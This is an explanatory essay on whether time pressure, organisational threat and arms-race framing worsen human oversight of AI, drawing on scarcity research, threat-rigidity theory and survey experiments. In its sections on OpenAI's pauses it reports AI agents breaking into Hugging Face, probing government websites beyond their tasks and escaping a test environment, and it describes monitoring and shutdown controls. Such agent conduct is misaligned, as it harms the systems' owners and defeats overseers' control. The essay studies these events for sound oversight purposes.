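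In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* (2020), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, who proposed the theory, reanalysed the larger of Carvalho's two samples. They argued that a week before payday is too early for people to feel short of money, especially if they are paid every two weeks. People who took the survey no more than three days before payday scored 4.8% lower on a test of self-control than those who took it after payday. But the survey had opened at least a week before payday, so the lower-scoring group had put it off for at least four days, while the comparison group included people who answered promptly. People who put off a survey may be busier or less attentive for reasons unrelated to money. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they found a similar but smaller gap after adjusting for the differences they could measure. They also say the result depends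 on which measures they use.

O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, tried to repeat 20 studies from the scarcity literature. According to the sentence quoted in *Scarcity*, four of the attempts gave significant results. In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), the researchers withdrew one attempt because its materials had differed from the original study's, and ran it again. They also corrected two analyses, neither of which was significant before or after. The true count must therefore be between three and five. The researchers had also first written that all 20 original results were significant, but two were published null results.

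The success rate of about one in five is only indirect evidence about reasoning, because some of the studies in FORRT's atlas of replications tested other things, such as whether parents spend more on daughters or sons in a recession and whether economic insecurity makes pain feel worse. One attempt that FORRT records as successful was about borrowing, and the finding on borrowing also replicated in the games.

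Two recent meta-analyses address reasoning more directly, and their results seem to conflict. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (de Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024) pooled data on 111,852 people and found that those with less money did worse on cognitive tests (g = −0.43). Much of this evidence compares poor people with rich people, who differ in many other ways. Accounting for education reduced the effect to −0.15.

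*The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) included only experiments and natural experiments in which people's money really changed. Across 14 studies with 30,341 people, having more money improved performance by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.18. That would put the average person with more money at the 52nd percentile of those without it. The data were only 1.35 times more probable if money has an effect than if it has none, which is hardly evidence of an effect. This is a better estimate of whether scarcity itself impairs thinking than a comparison of richer and poorer people, because poor schooling can lower both income and test scores.

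The pattern also differs from that of acute stress, whose clearest effect is to impair working memory. Szecsi and colleagues found moderate evidence that money makes no difference to memory, including working memory. Their results for self-control and similar abilities fit the theory better (g = 0.11) but were still inconclusive. Cash gifts seemed to help slightly, but this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

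Some field studies still find an effect. Szecsi and colleagues describe one by Supreet Kaur and others in India, in which workers who received nearly a month's wages early made fewer attentional errors than those still waiting to be paid. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, a 2026 experiment in rural China, repeated the mall shoppers' task in two provinces. Thinking about an urgent need for money lowered scores on the reasoning test from 61.5% to 54.6% in Yunnan but had no effect in Shaanxi. Neither income nor the time since people were last paid explained who was affected.

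Uncertainty may matter more than the shortage itself. Mani and colleagues cite a study of Brazilian farmers by Guilherme Lichand and Mani, in which the risk of drought impaired thinking at many levels of income, while low income did so only in the poorest areas. Uncertainty is also closer than shortage to a lack of psychological security, which includes expecting one's needs to go on being met. The Americans awaiting payday may have been unaffected because they knew when their money would arrive. But Szecsi and colleagues could not test the role of uncertainty across studies, and they count the Brazilian study as a failed replication of the earlier result from sugarcane farmers.

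### An overseer short of time

None of these experiments involved overseeing AI, so applying them to overseers is an inference. The best-supported prediction is that people who are short of time will borrow it from later work, even at a high interest rate. Suppose a reviewer has five hours to check 60 outputs, or five minutes each. When she falls behind, she stops writing notes on why she approved each output, which saves three minutes per output. If a colleague later needs six minutes to reconstruct her reasons for each one, she has borrowed time at the same 100% interest as the blueberry players.

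A release committee can borrow similarly by approving a model now and promising to finish a safety test after launch. Unlike the players, overseers sometimes have good reason to borrow. A reviewer who finds instructions for making a poison should spend as long on them as she needs, even if that leaves less time for a dozen marketing emails.

What would help overseers depends on why they borrow time. If time pressure makes them forget the later consequences, a reminder might be enough. But if they borrow because they keep running out of time, as the reanalysis of the blueberry game suggests, they need more time or fewer outputs to check. Reminders may not work anyway, since the previews didn't help players who were short of time in either the original experiment or the repeat.

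A manager could also forbid the borrowing, for example by making the note a condition of approval. Poor players scored better when they could not borrow, in both the 2012 and 2019 experiments. But a reviewer who runs out of time leaves outputs unchecked, which is more serious than losing a few points in a game. The rule would make oversight safer only if unchecked outputs are not released.

There is much less reason to expect a shortage of time to make overseers worse at reasoning in general. The evidence that scarcity impairs reasoning comes mostly from studies of money, where the best estimate of the effect is close to zero. People may have made more mistakes in the earlier countdown experiments only because they had too little time for the task. An experimenter could test for a loss of reasoning ability by giving all reviewers the same five minutes for one output and telling only some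 of them that 59 more are waiting.

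## Do organisations under threat become rigid?

An organisation may respond badly to a threat even if the reviewer who works for it does not. Its managers may listen to fewer people, keep more decisions for themselves, or skip a test from which they would have learned something new. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton (1981) argued that these responses form a single pattern, which they called threat rigidity.

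### What the hypothesis predicts

According to the hypothesis, a threat to vital interests makes people take in less information, because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels to find out what is going on. It also leaves decisions to fewer people, higher up. Both effects push people towards the response they know best.

Staw and colleagues expected threat to make individuals, groups and whole organisations rigid. If the release committee at an AI company learns that a rival will launch in two weeks, each member may read only the summary of the safety report. The committee may stop inviting the engineer who keeps raising objections. The company may then hand the decision to the chief executive, who approves the model because the company has always launched on schedule.

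Staw and colleagues built the hypothesis from existing research and collected no new data. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, an online summary of their paper, notes that the evidence on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s. The studies of people, groups and organisations also used overlapping but different ideas of threat and control, and Staw and colleagues admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative. Newer experiments on individuals have not helped much. They suggest that acute stress slightly impairs working memory, but they leave unsettled whether it narrows attention. An organisation could still become rigid without anyone feeling afraid, because managers in a crisis may get more messages than they can read.

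The predictions for groups depend on where people think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it.

| | Outside threat that the group expects to beat | Fault within the group, or a threat it expects to lose to |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Rises | Falls |
| Leaders | Gain support | Lose their hold |
| Dissent | Members play it down | Members voice it |
| Control | Tightens | Loosens |

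According to Psych Safety's summary, people usually forget the predictions in the last column. They matter for AI companies because a rival's launch is an outside threat, while a model's escape from its test environment is a sign of the company's own failings. If the predictions are right, executives will unite after a rival's launch but argue among themselves after an escape.

The hypothesis also suggests a different cause of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for close-knit groups suppressing doubts and agreeing on a bad decision. Staw and colleagues pointed out that all of Janis's cases involved groups facing an outside threat, so the threat, rather than closeness, may have caused the bad decisions. They cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. If they are right, a close-knit release committee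 is not a problem in itself, but it may need an outside critic most when a competitor is about to launch.

Rigidity is not always a mistake. Staw and colleagues thought that falling back on a proven response could be right when conditions change gradually and harmful when they change radically. *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) proposes that organisations meet familiar threats with ready-made responses, which they try in a predictable order. A company that finds a known kind of security flaw should probably follow its usual routine, but that routine may be useless if hundreds of its AI agents start cooperating in a way nobody has seen before.

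### Rigid or reckless?

Researchers have cited the threat-rigidity hypothesis for more than forty years. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that it had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop the theory. They ask researchers to work out which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions, and to study the effects over time and at more than one level of analysis. The number of papers that cite the hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to how well it has been confirmed.

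Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, seems to predict the opposite of caution. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to take risks to avoid a loss. Suppose a company expects to lose $50 million in business if it delays a model for more tests. If it launches now, there is a 50% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 50% chance of a scandal that costs $100 million. The expected loss is $50 million either way. But in a common version of the theory, a loss of *x* feels as bad as *x* to the power of 0.88, multiplied by a constant:

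delay: 50^0.88 ≈ 31.3

launch: 0.5 × 100^0.88 ≈ 28.8

Launching feels less bad, so the company gambles. (The calculation leaves out the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, which would make the gamble look even better.) If the same amounts were gains, the company would prefer the certain gain.

Threat rigidity predicts that the company will do what it usually does. If it usually runs six weeks of tests, it will keep testing, whereas prospect theory predicts that it will launch. But if it usually launches on schedule, both theories predict a launch, and researchers can't tell from its behaviour which is right. To test one theory against the other, they have to know a company's habits before the threat arrives.

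Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, tested prospect theory and threat rigidity together. They separated the features of a threat that matter in each theory, roughly the prospect of a loss in the first and a loss of control in the second. A company can expect to lose customers while it still has many ways to respond, or it can lose control of events before it loses any money. They also compared a model in which threats lead directly to certain actions with one in which the organisation's characteristics alter the response. Threats had the effects earlier research predicted, both directly and in combination with those characteristics, but opportunities did not. So a threatened company may be cautious or bold, and a manager can't assume that calling a rival's launch an opportunity would reverse the effect of calling it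 a threat.

*How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, by Asija and Ringov, provides some of the best causal evidence that organisations under threat become rigid. It followed firms over time in a quasi-natural experiment, where events outside the researchers' control exposed some firms to a threat and spared others. The threat of losing knowledge made firms' research and development more rigid, though some firms stayed adaptive. This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a survey of troubled firms could provide. But it bears only indirectly on oversight, because a company can be slow to change its research and still test its products carefully.

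Another weakness of studies of troubled firms is that rigidity may have caused the trouble. Amabile and Conti (1999) cite research in which companies that were laying people off had less trust and more fear, and declining organisations resisted change. Decline may have made these organisations rigid, or they may have declined because they had always resisted change. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five fast-growing Australian firms around the time of the global financial crisis and suggest that rigidity can cause a crisis as well as result from one. *Turning Fear Into a Weapon for Change in Response to Threats* (2025) describes how nine Chinese firms managed negative emotions and change when they faced outside threats. These two studies can show what is possible, but they cover too few firms to show how often it happens.

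One set of experiments on individuals counts partly against the hypothesis. In *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* (Laycock, 2025), people made complex decisions in a virtual world where the threat came from the decision itself, unlike the electric shocks in earlier experiments. They did worse under threat but also persisted less, whereas rigid people should stick with what they were doing. If overseers react like this, a threatened committee might abandon a sound testing plan too soon, which a manager who worried only about stubbornness would not expect.

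### Safety testing cut short

AI companies have recently faced fierce competition and frightening incidents, and we can examine whether they used more or less information during this time. Their behaviour can't prove the hypothesis, because nobody measured how threatened their executives felt, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without these pressures.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers got days, sometimes less than a week, to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The company was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

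*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. Other outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), relayed the same report, so they aren't separate evidence. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about it, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they need.

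If the report is right, OpenAI probably had less information when it released its models, which fits the part of the hypothesis about information. The sources said that the shorter tests were less thorough, though a shorter test isn't necessarily worse, since automated tests can do more in a day.

The cut in testing fits less well with the claim that threatened organisations fall back on habit. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, so following habit would have meant keeping the long tests. If launching quickly counted as its habit, almost any decision would. Prospect theory explains the cut more easily, as a gamble to avoid losing ground to rivals.

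There is also little evidence that control became more concentrated. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that the new head of its safety advisory group was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. A former employee complained that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised. Both remarks suggest that few people had the full picture, but we can't call this a response to threat without knowing how the company worked before the competition intensified.

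The simplest rival explanation is money, since calm executives might also shorten the tests if an earlier launch were worth enough. To separate fear from incentives, a researcher could compare teams that faced the same competition but felt more or less threatened by it. If the teams that felt more threatened cut more tests, fear probably played some part.

### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI responded to a different sort of threat by slowing down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026),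 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which models learn by trial and reward. It also restricted what models could reach from its research systems and began to rewrite its safety rules.

A second pause followed in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI was reviewing incidents in which its agents had searched federal websites and gone beyond what they were asked to do. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training of a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used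 in other safety-critical industries.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the new arrangements. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds.

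OpenAI was gathering more information than before. It expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work, and it brought in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two months earlier, Transluce had said publicly that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Under threat rigidity, a group facing an outside threat should loosen its ties with outsiders. OpenAI's invitation to Transluce suggests that it was not doing this.

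But the threat was largely OpenAI's own failings, so the hypothesis does not predict that staff would unite. It predicts that control would loosen, but in some ways control tightened, with new restrictions and a quick way to halt training. These are mainly controls over machines, whereas Staw and colleagues were concerned with which people have influence. Being able to halt training quickly could give overseers more influence. To tell whether it does, we would need to know who may halt training and whether a junior researcher's warning is enough to make them do so.

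The extra information also has to change decisions. A good sign would be if an outside assessor found a problem OpenAI had missed and the company delayed a model because of it.

There are several rival explanations:

- **Publicity:** Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links the company's new caution to resignations and viral warnings from former researchers. But OpenAI later dated its second pause from 20 September, five days before it disclosed the review of the incidents on government websites. If that date is right, the disclosure did not cause the pause, though wider public pressure still could have.
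- **Computing power:** Siddiqui also reports that heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's capacity, so that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a large training run could free up chips. It would not explain why the company let in outside assessors.
- **Law:** In May, OpenAI had already published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Legal duties may explain some of the paperwork, but they don't explain why the pauses came in August and September.

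The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI learned its models were more dangerous than it had thought. A calm company would also stop training after its agents broke into another firm's systems. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the company said its aim was to make sure the technology was safe. The incidents both alarmed executives and gave them new information, and we can't tell from outside which changed their minds.

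### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that this is a "very substantial" delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half that gap.

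Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that outside evaluators get access like that of employees and that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

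The evaluators should broaden the information Anthropic uses. The delay and the 14-day wait will add information only if someone uses the time for tests. It is also unclear whether these measures were a response to threat. Amodei was clearly worried about AI in general, but a secure company that took its duties seriously might do the same. The case is therefore weak evidence that threat makes companies careful, and also weak evidence that security does.

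Anthropic's pause could also be partly for show. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) combine prospect theory with threat rigidity to explain how organisations respond when their legitimacy is at stake, and they distinguish substantive from symbolic action. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. One reply was that faking a pause after so public a statement would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work, which makes the pause harder to dismiss as a gesture. The length of the pause is less informative than what Anthropic would otherwise have done in that time, which only Anthropic knows.

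Lotz notes that the essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and shortly before power was due to shift in Washington. A company in that position has reasons to look responsible to legislators, though investors might dislike a delay. Safety can also help recruitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Other companies then usually become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

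### Frightened staff

The people who build the models may see threats differently. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, so we can't tell from the story what share of employees agreed.

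Staw and colleagues would predict open disagreement when people blame their own organisation for the threat. That disagreement could also give executives information they would otherwise lack. But staff may talk to reporters either because everyone in the company is arguing freely or because nobody there will listen, and the difference is a matter of psychological safety. To tell these apart, an outside assessor could check whether managers recorded objections to a release and answered them before deciding.

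Companies can also prepare for this before they are under pressure. Plotnick and Turoff (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that two sets of methods from dangerous industries can reduce rigidity. One is crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share what they know and to question the captain. The other comes from high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants, where staff treat small anomalies as possible signs of a larger failure. Plotnick and Turoff drew on existing research and did not test either method on people who oversee AI. A release committee could easily try the first by asking its most junior member to speak before the chief executive does.

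## Does calling AI an arms race change what people decide?

Arms-race framing describes AI development as a contest that one side must win. In most versions the rivals are the United States and China, though AI executives who worry about a rival usually mean another company, while politicians more often mean another country. Critics say this language leads officials and voters to reject safety rules they would otherwise accept. If they are right, and if the language works by frightening people, it could be one way that feeling threatened leads to worse oversight of AI.

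### Safety rules as surrender

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of both race talk and an actual race, including giving people a reason to cut corners on safety and making conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites that paper, suggests that the talk could do harm even if nobody were racing, by leading people to divide the world into an in-group and an out-group and to see ethical considerations as "impediments" to remove. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the arms-race story reflects a mistaken view of the risks from AI and adds new ones.

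*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies have used the arms race story to argue against regulation. Abiri, a law professor, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In 2025, President Trump called AI safeguards a threat to "American technological leadership". The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the arms race to China. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

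Some of the examples fit better than others. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That is an argument about economic growth, and he could have made it even if China had no AI companies. But in the same speech he warned about authoritarian regimes that use AI to strengthen their armies.

According to Abiri, giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if moving faster gives a country a lasting lead, rules slow it down a lot, and the lead makes it safer despite the lost safeguards. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Whether racing is rational is a separate question, but the assumptions help show what bad judgment would look like here. An official who opposes a rule because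 it would slow developers down has at least considered the second assumption if compliance takes six months, but not if it takes an afternoon.

Abiri shows that people use race language to argue against rules, but doesn't show that this language changes anyone's mind. Politicians and companies may already oppose the rules and cite China as a respectable reason for doing so. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, makes this accusation about antitrust law, and says that companies also use the race to resist privacy rules and win public funding. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* acknowledges that some advocates of the race story are sincere, but says others want government contracts or looser regulation. If an executive doesn't believe the story, fear of China can't be impairing her judgment, but she could still frighten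 her listeners.

People also use race language for other purposes. In *Mainframes*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. Most writers and speakers who described AI as a competition did so to explain the state of the world, though a growing share wanted to motivate change or criticise the description itself. In the United States, those who used it to motivate change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The share of AI articles that mentioned competition peaked in 2015. However, three publications are a narrow sample, and Abiri thinks the race has come to dominate policy since 2022, after the study period.

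### The case for naming the rivalry

There is a real rivalry behind the talk of an arms race. In 2017, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that race talk reflected real changes in strategy. CSET criticises the arms-race story for hiding which uses of AI matter most, but also considers American leadership in strategic areas an important aim.

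Naming a rival can also help a proposal succeed. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is true, mentioning Chinese hackers might help supporters of AI safety pass a bill to fund security testing or protect model weights from theft. Rivalry can also be an argument for tighter controls. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), President Biden emphasised keeping AI technology away from adversaries such as China, who might use it for cyberattacks or military purposes.

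Sacks was describing how Washington works, not reporting a measurement. The ban on state regulation is a counterexample, because its supporters often mentioned China and it still did not become law.

A real arms race can also coexist with strict safety limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed some of the first formal methods for analysing risk. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, he recommended that nuclear power cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He also thought that society should decide how much risk to accept and that engineers should only estimate it.

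Khlaaf and Myers West use this story to argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now cite a supposed arms race with China to justify looser limits for military AI, which they say will make the country less secure. The comparison is imperfect because Starr's limit was for power stations, not weapons. But it suggests that a rivalry's effect on safety depends partly on who sets the limits. People who talk about a race don't always conclude they should abandon safeguards.

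### Three short articles about a race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages on 2,000 American adults in a survey published by GovAI (2019), a research group on AI governance. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and other systems. Three of the four groups then read a little more:

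- **Stay ahead:** American leaders want much more investment in AI, and a leaked government memo says China could win the race.
- **Risk of war:** the race could lead to catastrophic accidents, and Elon Musk calls competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** this article gives the same warning about accidents, but quotes Stephen Hawking, who says AI could be disastrous but could also do good if people manage it properly.

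The fourth group, the control group, read nothing more. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The researchers scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and gave people who said "I don't know" the overall average. The published answers give these results:

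| Article | Agree on military investment | Disagree on military investment | Mean score, military investment | Mean score, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Risk of war | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the articles did little to change people's preferences, with one exception. The article about the risk of war reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". This sounds as if more than a quarter of supporters had changed their minds, but the share who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The 27% is the fall in the mean score as a fraction of the control group's score:

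(0.613 − 0.446) ÷ 0.613 ≈ 27%

This percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the means would have been 3.613 and 3.446, and the fall would have been about 5%. A better measure is the difference between the means in standard deviations, which is about 0.15, a small effect.

The difference may even be due to chance. The researchers compared three articles with the control group on two statements, which makes six comparisons. By a rough calculation, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant for a single comparison but not after a standard correction for six. The "common humanity" article began with the same warning about accidents, yet it hardly changed support for military investment. Perhaps Hawking's more hopeful quotation made the warning less alarming, or perhaps people reacted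 to Musk himself. We can't tell which, because the researchers didn't ask readers how frightened they were.

If the effect is real, it complicates the critics' argument. The "risk of war" article also described AI as a race, but it made people slightly less willing to join it. The article that urged them to stay ahead did not raise support for military investment, which fell slightly.

The experiment can't show what arms-race framing itself does, because the control group had also read that a race was beginning and both statements mentioned the arms race. It measured what three articles added for people who had already heard about the race. If the first paragraph had frightened everyone into supporting military investment, the four groups would still have looked much alike. Measuring the effect of the framing would require another group that read about American spending on AI without any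 mention of a rival or a race.

Many people also saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Those who read about the risk of war were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. That might be better judgment if military investment makes cooperation harder, but the survey couldn't measure whether it was.

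### Learning what a rival is doing

In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz varied information about rivals more directly. Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, if other countries or armed groups were developing them. A 2018 Brookings survey also found that Americans were divided about using AI in warfare, but that support rose if adversaries were developing it.

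These results fit the idea that a rival makes people more willing to take risks with AI, but they don't show that fear impaired anyone's judgment. A calm person might oppose autonomous weapons if nobody else has them, and support them as a deterrent if an enemy does. Telling people that a rival has a weapons programme gives them a new fact. To test the effect of calling the situation an arms race, an experiment should keep the facts the same and change only the description.

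Newer research on military AI covers more countries but addresses different questions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveys 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, to examine whether they distinguish between military uses of AI that differ in how lethal and how automated they are. It also measures how hawkish people are and how much they trust the major powers. The results could show whether people who distrust rivals are more supportive of military AI, but not whether arms-race language made them distrustful or supportive.

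A frightening scenario may also make people expect more cooperation. In a small pilot experiment, 42 people from an online community estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half first read a scenario that asked them to imagine being the American president. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China would soon put it in charge of its armed forces, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. Although 38% of those who read the scenario authorised the strike, the group as a whole gave higher estimates than the control group for all four kinds of cooperation. For example, it put the chance of an agreement not to use AI to make new biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% in the control group.

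The combined difference was barely significant (p = 0.040), and with about 21 people in each group it is weak evidence. The four estimates also came from the same people, so they don't independently confirm one another. Expecting cooperation is also different from supporting it. Someone might expect a narrow escape to force both countries to negotiate, but still want her own country to strike first.

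### Emails to legislators

Most of these participants were members of the public. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment with legislators, who write AI rules. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators and invite them to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story about, for example, growing competition with China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

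Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, but those who received neutral facts engaged just as much. Emails about the economic and geopolitical side of AI drew no more engagement than those about its social and ethical side, whichever party the legislator belonged to. So mentioning China does not seem to have made state legislators pay more attention. Federal policymakers may respond differently, and so may state legislators now that AI is a much bigger political issue than it was in 2021.

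The experiment has some advantages over a survey. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that the experiment was preregistered, and the legislators were responding to what looked like ordinary email. But a click shows that a legislator was interested, not what she concluded. She might click on a story about China because it alarms her, because she is curious, or because she is already writing a bill. The experiment also combined economic and geopolitical messages in one category, so it did not isolate the effect of describing AI as an arms race.

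Short messages can change views on AI policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's effects on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. The messages were not about arms races, but the result shows that good news can reduce support for AI rules, so a fall in support for regulation is not by itself a sign of fear.

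### What Americans choose

In polls, many Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want safety rules, after years of hearing politicians talk about an AI race. If that talk made safety rules seem like giving up the race, we might expect people who want the country to lead to oppose the rules.

In spring 2025, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest, 72% chose 6 or more and 37% chose 10. When asked how concerned they were about China becoming the leader, 72% chose 6 or more and 38% chose 10. RAND funded the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

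RAND's researchers conclude that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race that the country must win. But people can think leadership very important without thinking it worth any sacrifice, and neither question mentioned sacrifices. Fear of China may also not be the main reason people want America to lead. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, and the researchers suggest that many Americans care about leading because they see AI as an opportunity.

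Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found less enthusiasm. 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. We can't conclude that support had fallen since 2025, because Pew's respondents chose from worded answers rather than the numbers RAND used. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54% to 34%), which might reflect Trump's language about "global dominance" or the views that made them Republicans.

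Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was. A politician who says the country is falling behind is therefore telling many people what they already believe. That belief makes it harder to test the effect of race framing on Americans, because a control group that reads nothing about China may already have a race in mind.

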